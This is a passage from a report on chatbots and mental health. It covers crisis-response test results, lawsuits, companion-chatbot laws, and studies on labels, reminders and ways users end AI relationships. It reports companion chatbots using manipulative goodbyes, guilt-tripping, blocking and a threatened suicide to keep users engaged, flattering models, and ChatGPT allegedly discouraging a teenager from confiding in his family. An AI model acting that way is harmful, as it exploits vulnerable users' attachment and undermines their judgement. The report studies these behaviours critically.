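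The company announced the figures with an update to GPT-5 that more than 170 clinicians had advised on. The table shows the updated model's test results. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

| Type of conversation | Drop in undesired replies, graded by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August version | Acceptable replies, October version |
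|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' grades are the better evidence, because the automated tests measure how well a model follows OpenAI's own rules. The grades show a real improvement, but a 52% drop in bad replies could mean a fall from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 2%. The clinicians also agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had graded by coin toss. The error rates don't describe ordinary use either, because OpenAI chose conversations that it expected to go wrong.

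OpenAI had started making other changes before the update. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which can alert parents to signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's account. It also said it had begun sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before they answer (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). In January 2026 it began rolling out age prediction, which uses an account's history and patterns of use to estimate whether the user is under 18. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get stricter protections, and adults mistaken for minors can prove their age. Trusted Contact followed in May.

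Anthropic reported, according to Peart and colleagues, that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

### When distress comes out gradually

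Companies mostly test their models on distress that users state clearly. Peart and colleagues tested what happens when users reveal it in passing. With three community mental health support workers in London, they wrote a conversation in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They added five remarks suggesting depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, in milder and more serious versions. One of the mildest was "sorry slow, not sleeping well".

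In some conversations, the user made all five remarks in their 21st message. In others, the user made one remark in every fifth message, ending with the 21st. Two of the support workers decided what a good reply to that message would be, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the danger first. They expected nearly identical replies in both cases. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations in June and July 2026. The table shows how often each model's reply met the support workers' standard, and how often it at least suggested getting support.

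| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | Suggested support, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

As the last column shows, GPT-5.5 usually suggested some kind of support despite its 3% figure, but less firmly than the support workers wanted. Grok 4.3 did worse in a different way, because 57% of its replies did not acknowledge the distress at all.

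These figures may exaggerate the failures. The grades covered only the reply to the user's last message, so a model that had suggested seeing a doctor ten messages earlier could lose marks for not repeating the suggestion. The user also followed a script, and responded to a question about their well-being by talking about the next task. The researchers tested the models with extended reasoning turned off and without the classifiers and standing instructions that companies add to their products. But these limits apply to all six models, and the two Claude models still did far better than the others. A Claude model graded the replies and might have been biased towards other Claude models, although its grades closely matched those of a researcher on a sample of 80.

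Peart and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that companies may concentrate on explicit statements of suicidal intent because they can write a policy for those, test it and defend it in court. The second is that companies' guidelines differ. Anthropic asks Claude to protect the user's interests and volunteer information they would want, while OpenAI's guidelines say the assistant must never override what the user has asked for. The researchers could test the second explanation by giving the same model each kind of instruction, but have not yet done so.

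The results look much better when the danger is plainer. *K-Bench* (2026) tested 33 models on 200 invented conversations, most of them involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drug misuse. The leading models scored above 95 for handling risk, and the automated judge agreed with clinicians on 94.2% of the items both rated. The best current models can therefore respond well to a crisis once they recognise it. Peart and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues in which three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when a user's messages arrived as a single prompt, but in 50% when the same messages were spread over a five-turn conversation. The single prompt also told the assistants to consider everything the user had said, which may explain part of the gap.

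Long conversations bring further problems. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. But *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a safe first reply does not reliably predict how a model will behave later. In *DelusionEval*, models more often failed to discourage self-harm as the researchers included more of the earlier chat. Real conversations can run to thousands of messages over several weeks, far more than the 21 that Peart and colleagues analysed.

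### What families allege and what courts have decided

Two cases about teenagers have drawn the most attention. In one, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died. Garcia and other families made claims of negligence, wrongful death and defective products. In 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined to rule that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. Such a ruling would have made this kind of case much harder to win.

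In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms are secret, and Nolan reports that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. So no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

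Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT held harmful conversations with him for months, helped him write a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his family, as Arshad (2025) reports. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the product, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

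Both accounts of the conversations could be true. A count of referrals doesn't show what the chatbot wrote in its other replies, and the next message can undermine a referral. If ChatGPT did refer him more than 100 times, that is also evidence that repeating the referral was not enough and that someone needed to do more.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides, Fortune reported. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases, including the Raines', in one proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers leading the families' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting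 to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

States have sued as well, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. This may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because a state can show that a company misled its customers without showing what caused a particular death.

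### What companion-chatbot laws require

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

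California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires chatbot operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

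From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. The count will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that a company detects danger well, that it shows a helpline to many users who aren't in crisis, or that many of its users are in distress. It would be easier to interpret if operators also had to report how many people used the referral.

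SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions, so it may apply to some general-purpose assistants as well as products sold as companions. New York's definition is narrower because it depends on whether the chatbot has features such as asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act applies to some AI services, but Peart and colleagues say that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside its definitions.

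Peart and colleagues point out a bigger gap, which is that both American laws apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The user in their mild depression scenario mentions poor sleep, low appetite and avoiding people, but never suicide. A chatbot could probably ignore all of these signs and still comply with both laws. A duty to notice them would be hard to write into law, and a badly written one could push companies to treat every tired user as a patient.

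### Privacy, the police and services that are full

Human review means that strangers read some of the most private things people write. In the invented example, they would read 9,990 conversations by people who were not in crisis. OpenAI limits what a trusted contact learns, and adults choose whether to have one. Teenagers have less protection, because the alert goes to a parent they did not choose. A parent will be the right person for most teenagers, but the alert could put a teenager whose distress comes from violence at home in more danger. A company could reduce this risk by letting teenagers name another adult as well.

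Contact with the police can directly harm a person in crisis. *The Washington Post*, which has recorded fatal police shootings in the United States since 2015, found signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people killed. Human crisis services use the police sparingly. The 988 Lifeline, the national US helpline, says that fewer than 2% of its calls lead to emergency services, usually because its counsellors can calm the situation first. A chatbot company has less information than a counsellor on the phone, so it has reason to be at least as careful.

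Yet companies also face lawsuits for failing to call the police. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account for planning violence and did not tell the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The case concerns danger to other people, where the argument for overriding privacy is stronger. But fear of such lawsuits may also lead companies to report more suicidal users, which would protect the companies more than the users.

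If people expect a chatbot to report them, some may stop confiding in it. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center valued AI as a place to voice suicidal feelings without anyone acting on them. In an experiment cited by Peart and colleagues, people who thought a screening interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose personal information, and showed sadness more intensely, than people who thought a human was involved. If a company adds human reviewers, its users may therefore be less open, which would make it harder to notice when they are in danger.

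This is a good argument against secret or automatic reporting, but a weaker one against asking directly or offering a helpline, neither of which exposes the user. It is also a reason to tell people in advance what will happen, since a user who finds out afterwards may never confide in a chatbot again. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing how much people disclose with and without knowing that a reviewer may read the conversation.

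The last objection is that a chatbot often refers people to services that have no room for them. Peart and colleagues report that about 1.7 million people in England were waiting for mental health care in 2025, by the British Medical Association's estimate. They also report a survey of more than 14,000 users of community services there, in which 42% said their mental health had got worse while they waited. For someone already waiting for care, being told to seek professional help can sound like a dismissal.

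A helpline can often respond the same day, unlike a course of therapy, so the objection about waiting for care has less force in an acute crisis. It has more force when a chatbot ends the conversation after giving a referral. A chatbot can help someone get through the wait by asking who could stay with them tonight or drafting a message to that person. It can also help them write a safety plan, a short list of their warning signs, what has helped before and whom to contact. In 2018 Stanley and colleagues found that emergency patients who made such a plan with hospital staff and then received follow-up calls were about 45% less likely to show suicidal behaviour over the next six months than patients who got usual care. The study wasn't randomised. People also made the follow-up calls, so a chatbot that helps write the plan would still need someone to phone the user the next day.

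## Does a clear role protect users' judgement?

Role clarity means making plain, in words and behaviour, what an AI is, what it can responsibly do and where its competence ends. A chatbot does some of this when it refers someone to a helpline, but role clarity applies to ordinary conversations too. The term covers three different measures. The first is a label telling users that they are talking to an AI. The second is a statement of limits, which covers what the AI can't judge, such as a quarrel it has heard only one side of. The third is fitting behaviour, which means that the chatbot's replies match its stated role. For example, a chatbot presented as an aid to thinking doesn't tell users what to conclude.

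Suppose a woman tells a general-purpose assistant that her partner has barely spoken to her for a month and asks whether she should leave him. The assistant could answer as an oracle: "He has checked out of this relationship. Leave before he wastes more of your time." It could answer as a friend: "I hate that you're going through this. You deserve so much better, and I'm always here." Or it could answer as a thinking aid: "A month of silence sounds lonely. I can't tell from here why he has gone quiet, and he might describe the month differently. Which way were you leaning before you asked me? Is there someone who knows you both?"

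The same model could write all three replies under the same label. The oracle claims knowledge it doesn't have. The friend gives no explicit verdict, but "you deserve so much better" implies one, and "I'm always here" invites her to come back to the chat instead of talking to him. The thinking aid leaves the decision with her, which may disappoint someone who wanted an answer. That reply would also be wrong if she had written that he hits her, because she would then need to be told plainly that she is in danger and helped to get safe.

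### Labels tell people what they already know

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of label on 1,500 UK adults just before the rule took effect. Each person discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for it with facts and to hide that aim. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and the third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions.

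| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98–99% of people knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

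The sycophancy experiments suggest that labelling an AI would do little to protect users' judgement, even if they didn't already know they were talking to one. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery influenced people about equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. If so, correcting a mistake about who is speaking won't remove that influence. Labels may still be useful where people often can't tell whether something comes from an AI, as with a voice on the telephone or a post in a news feed. People may also have a right to know what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't change their minds.

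Knowing that a chatbot is a machine does not stop people from seeing it as humanlike. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told them it was a chatbot and barred it from claiming to be human, but 68% still rated it humanlike and 75% rated it conscious. Much of the second figure probably came from asking about consciousness directly, since fewer than 0.5% mentioned it unprompted. When people explained their impressions in their own words, they wrote mostly about how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their perspective and how fast it replied, none of which changes when it is labelled a chatbot.

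### Reminders that return

People who know that a chatbot is a machine might forget it during a long conversation. Volpato and colleagues found signs of this in their study, where the chatbots' personal, positive language seemed to discourage people from keeping it in mind. This is the best argument for repeatedly reminding users that they are talking to a machine, as New York and California now require of some companion chatbots.

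Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may not work and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper of February 2026. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know their companions aren't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens attachment. The researchers also worry that people whose only source of comfort is a chatbot may feel lonelier each time they are reminded that it isn't human. They fear that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, a concern that draws on one young person's final message.

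Part of this argument undermines itself. If users already know they are talking to a machine, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it, so it is unlikely to deepen attachment that way. The worry about distress is more convincing, because a fact can hurt each time someone thinks about it, however well they know it. But this is still a prediction, and the labelling experiments don't test it, because they lasted one conversation and recruited members of the general public, not lonely people who had used a companion for a year.

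A fair trial would randomly assign companion users to get no reminders, reminders every three hours, or reminders that pause when the conversation turns to distress. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when to send reminders and when to hold them back. Lawmakers are requiring reminders before anyone knows how they affect the people they are meant to protect.

### When a statement of limits works

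A warning about a chatbot's faults gives users more information than a label, but it may not help much either. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, warning people about a chatbot's flattery did not reliably reduce its influence, even when they were also told that flattery can damage relationships and well-being. Both versions of the warning made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, so a warning might reduce dependence a little over time. But people felt just as understood and cared for as they did without a warning, which may be why the flattery still worked.

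Showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, perhaps because the disclosure was specific. People learned which position the chatbot would defend, how it would do so and that it would conceal its purpose, details that a general warning about flattery leaves out. People may also resist being pushed towards somebody else's view but welcome support for their own. That can't fully explain the result, because the disclosure had no detectably different effect on people who already supported the policy.

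Stating uncertainty about a particular answer seems to help for the same reason. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots' clarifying questions, cites research by Kim and colleagues in which 404 people answered medical questions. Those who saw a chatbot express doubt in the first person, with wording such as "I'm not sure, but", relied less on its answers and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. If a chatbot hedged every answer, though, people would soon ignore the hedges as they do banners.

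Disclosure also has drawbacks. People who saw the persuasive chatbot's instructions rated it about five points colder on a 100-point scale and found the conversation more manipulative. The experiment also required everyone to exchange at least two messages with it, whereas outside a study some would have left at once. Disclosure is also hard to apply to flattery, which usually comes from training and so leaves no instruction to disclose. A companion app's maker could disclose that it earns more when users stay longer, if that is true, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results don't show whether that would change how people respond to the app's advice.

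### What people lose when a chatbot sounds like a machine

Some critics would go further and remove the human-like cues. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, argue that personality and simulated warmth encourage people to treat a program as a social being. If those cues also give the program authority, removing them should make people defer to it less.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested part of this question with 2,400 people in six countries. The most machine-like version of their chatbot had a robot emoji and a factual tone. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, expressed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. People wrote more to the humanlike version. But in a game with real money at stake, they entrusted almost the same number of points to each version, and the researchers could rule out all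 but a small difference.

Some countries differed from the average. More humanlike design made Brazilians more inclined to trust the chatbot and see it as a friend, while humanlike design without added warmth had the opposite effect in Japan. These differences are tentative because only about 100 people used each version in each country. Giving points to a chatbot after discussing recipes with it is also very different from following its advice about a marriage.

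Changing how people think about AI, without altering the chatbot, had a similarly modest effect on reliance. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), people watched either a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. The companion video led them to credit the models with more mental abilities, such as having intentions. In a follow-up, 604 people then answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta 74–77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But the machine video made people warier when Theta contradicted itself, and they then agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups.

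Human-like cues therefore seem to affect attachment more than deference. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports this, since relationship-seeking behaviour made people like the model more and miss it more but hardly changed how helpful they found it. Removing the cues could still be worthwhile to limit attachment, but it would do little to protect users from bad advice.

Making chatbots less humanlike would also take away something many users want. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, 76% wanted a chatbot more humanlike than the one they had just used. Warmth may even help an honest adviser. In Cheng and colleagues' scenarios, a friendly style increased people's belief in the AI's integrity more when the AI criticised them than when it flattered them. The first-person expressions of doubt that improved people's medical answers are also a humanlike cue.

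The loss can be severe for someone who is already attached. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes an isolated person who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion over more than a year. An update then made its replies colder. The user knew it was a program but still grieved, and felt rejected and manipulated.

### Getting people to think first

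Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and enforced pauses to stop themselves from acting on a first impression. Designers call similar devices in software cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) defines them as devices that interrupt quick judgement and make people think analytically. A chatbot could use one by asking for the user's own view before giving advice.

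In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions of the idea. People had to either make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who were just given a suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy hard thinking, and Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy it less are most likely to surrender to an AI's answer.

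Forcing designs can also fail. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three of them did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and they helped people who dislike effortful thought particularly little. This is discouraging for personal advice, which also requires people to judge someone's future behaviour from an incomplete account.

Asking users to commit to a view first protects them from simply adopting the AI's answer, but it also tells a sycophantic chatbot which answer would please them. Few people solved Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle when the chatbot chose its examples after they had told it their guess. Users might do better to write their view down where the chatbot can't read it, then compare it with the advice.

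Giving reasons can make a wrong answer more persuasive, even though it seems to respect the user's judgement. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A user can check a sum quickly, but checking an explanation of a partner's silence may mean having the conversation the user was avoiding. *Is That Clear?* adds that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

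Questions may work better than explanations. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people are better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompt them to reason about an AI's answer. In a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, people judged the logic of arguments more accurately when the AI asked whether the conclusion followed than when it explained the logic. These arguments had right answers, however, so the experiment does not show that questions help people make wiser decisions about their lives.

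*Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, points out that designers usually add such prompts to a chatbot that otherwise just gives answers. It suggests building them into the role instead. A thinking aid would ask questions throughout, so users wouldn't see them as an obstacle to getting an answer.

Personal advice most often lacks the other person's perspective. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a young man described consulting ChatGPT before confronting someone: "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident." Cheng and colleagues' flattering chatbot seldom raised the other person's perspective, which may help explain why its users were less willing to make amends. But a chatbot that offers this perspective is guessing, and inventing an excuse for the other person can mislead the user as much as inventing an accusation. It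 should offer several possibilities and present them as guesses.

Suggesting who else to ask avoids the guesswork. Another participant in that study researched her medication with a chatbot and later stopped taking the medication. Her doctor didn't know how she had reached the decision. A suggestion to show the doctor what she had found would have done her no harm and would have involved someone who knew her history.

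The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives the best indication of how a balanced manner affects people over time. Users of the neutral chatbot were less set on following its advice than users of the flattering one. They also found the conversations less helpful and felt less good afterwards. Being less set on following the advice isn't necessarily better, since some of it was presumably sound. But the lower satisfaction may be tolerable, because users of the neutral chatbot also felt increasingly understood as the weeks went on.

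### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution comes closest to describing a thinking aid. Under it, Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and favour "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". Reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection" is acceptable, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn to program. If a person depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

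OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users towards its own agenda and tells it not to flatter them. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting real-world ties. It tells the assistant to support the user's connections with other people, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion, and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

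According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct instead ranks human control above an AI's capability and autonomy. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. These provisions keep people in control of the model, but a model could follow them all and still tell a woman to leave her partner.

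Companies have tested some of these instructions. Anthropic has graded Claude for sycophancy in real conversations, and OpenAI has graded replies to users who seemed emotionally reliant. Both measured whether the model followed the rule, not whether the rule helped anyone. The evidence on independent thinking is less encouraging, as *Who's in Charge?* found that Anthropic's preference model did not reliably favour replies that left decisions with the user. Microsoft published its draft before using it in training, so its instructions are stated but not tested.

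A company could test how a rule affects users by giving the same model two versions of the instruction and randomly assigning users to one of them. A month later, it could ask users what they had decided, whom they had consulted and whether they stood by their decision.

### Should an assistant ever act as a friend?

Maurich Novelli and colleagues think AI should serve mainly as a tool that supports human relationships. Their central objection is that the user confides in a system that is neither vulnerable nor accountable in return. The sociologist Sherry Turkle makes a related criticism in The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy*. She describes a man who asks his chatbot whether he is emotionally withholding and trusts its answer "because it doesn't care". A friend's answer would be valuable partly because the friend has felt the withholding.

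People who use companion chatbots often see them more favourably than people who don't. For *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) surveyed 82 regular users of Replika and 135 non-users in early 2023. On a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 very helpful, users rated its effect on their social interactions at 5.2 and on their relationships with family and friends at 4.8. Non-users, asked to imagine having a Replika, expected it to be harmful. The users came largely from a Reddit community of enthusiasts, so the survey was unlikely to reach people who had been harmed and left.

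The strongest argument for allowing AI friends is respect for adults. Adults do not have to prove that spending their evenings with a novel, a dog or a spouse is good for them, and the average effects of companion chatbots in trials have been small. A company that refuses companionship to a housebound widower for his own good should be able to show that he would otherwise find it elsewhere.

The usual reply is that the product shapes the user's choice. Kirk and colleagues found that people could miss a chatbot more while enjoying it less. A preference that a product has trained into someone deserves less deference than one they already had. This is a good reason to restrict how companies cultivate attachment, but a weaker reason to forbid the attachment itself. The argument is stronger for teenagers, whose choices the law already limits.

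Much of the dispute concerns behaviour that a company could remove while keeping the companionship. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who relied too much on companion chatbots, recommends replies that are warm, honest that the system is not human, and free of any suggestion that it has needs the user must satisfy. An adult who wants a companion loses little if it never pretends to be lonely. The woman with the silent partner could still get sympathy from such a companion at midnight, and it could tell her that it has never heard his side.

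## How can a person safely end a relationship with an AI?

People may stop talking to a chatbot for the night, cut down from every evening to one a week, or delete the app for good. Sometimes they have no choice, because the company changes or withdraws the model. An off-ramp is a designed way for users to reduce or end their reliance on an AI without being pressured to stay or cut off abruptly. A plain goodbye is enough when someone closes a chat, but someone about to lose a companion of two years needs time, and probably support from other people.

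### Saying goodnight

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye to the chatbot in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and more often in long conversations. A goodbye lets the app send one more message before the user leaves.

The researchers tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it gives 31%.

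"Manipulative" is a strong word for some of these replies, since the most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as a friend might. The test can't show whether companies asked for such replies or the models learned them in training, but Flourish's result shows that a company can avoid them.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, or in a more neutral goodbye, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

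| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the reply | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hint of something more | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
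| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | not tested | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | none | 0.23 | 46 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The hint kept people in the conversation longest without making them more inclined to quit the service. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would notice the clinging replies but miss the hint. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a bond with the AI.

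Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, but enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests they sent short retorts. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

The paper's claim that these tactics raise engagement "by up to 14×" refers to only about three extra messages and 80 extra seconds. One such delay matters little, but the time could add up for someone who says goodnight every evening. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, and someone who has their own reason to leave might be harder to delay.

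### Feeling responsible for a program

In the experiment, guilt did not explain why people stayed, perhaps because they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Chen and Hiniker's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes what happens in longer relationships. It draws on the same 16 young adults as their study of how AI romances develop, so it is not independent evidence, but it adds detail about what the companions wrote.

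One man told his companion that he was tired of studying. It said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began reassuring it. A woman swore repeatedly that she loved her companion, but it kept asking whether she really did. Another woman's companion blocked her when they quarrelled. She used up her free messages winning it back and had to pay for more.

In the worst case, a possessive AI character threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to break up with it. She knew it wasn't real, but the threat frightened her. Another user had based the character on a book, so the company may not have intended this behaviour, though it could have blocked such messages.

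Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. There is better evidence that chatbots behave this way than that companies intend them to. Thirteen participants shared chat excerpts, but they chose which ones, and some had already posted publicly about their relationships. The researchers also could not see how companies built the products, and a model trained on romantic fiction might plead without anyone planning it.

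The companions didn't always discourage other relationships. When the student with the mathematics exam said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that she should, but added that she would always have it. When she later decided to delete the app, the companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything".

### When the company ends the relationship

In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions. That month Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Replika's chief executive said the app had never been meant for erotic use. But many adults had built relationships around erotic role-play, and they described their companions as "cold" or "lobotomized" after the change. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn,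 2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that found depression and traumatic responses among users. In March the company restored the earlier version for people who had joined before February.

Users of general-purpose assistants can grieve too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from that period. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as work. One user wrote to the lost companion by name, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". Another had used it as a creative partner and called its removal without notice a blow to their business.

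OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could represent about 100,000 people a day. The 0.1% probably understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI also said that users' feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

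Safety is a better argument for withdrawing GPT-4o. OpenAI had to roll back an update that made the model too flattering, and it did much worse than GPT-5.4 in *DelusionEval*.

Many users objected on other grounds. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to classify 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers it a safety concern in itself when attachment leads users to oppose a model's retirement. That may be true of some users, but it doesn't address the complaint of someone who has lost a working tool they were paying for.

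Neither study of the hashtag shows how many users grieved or for how long. Lai's sample of posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who join a protest are likely to be the most upset.

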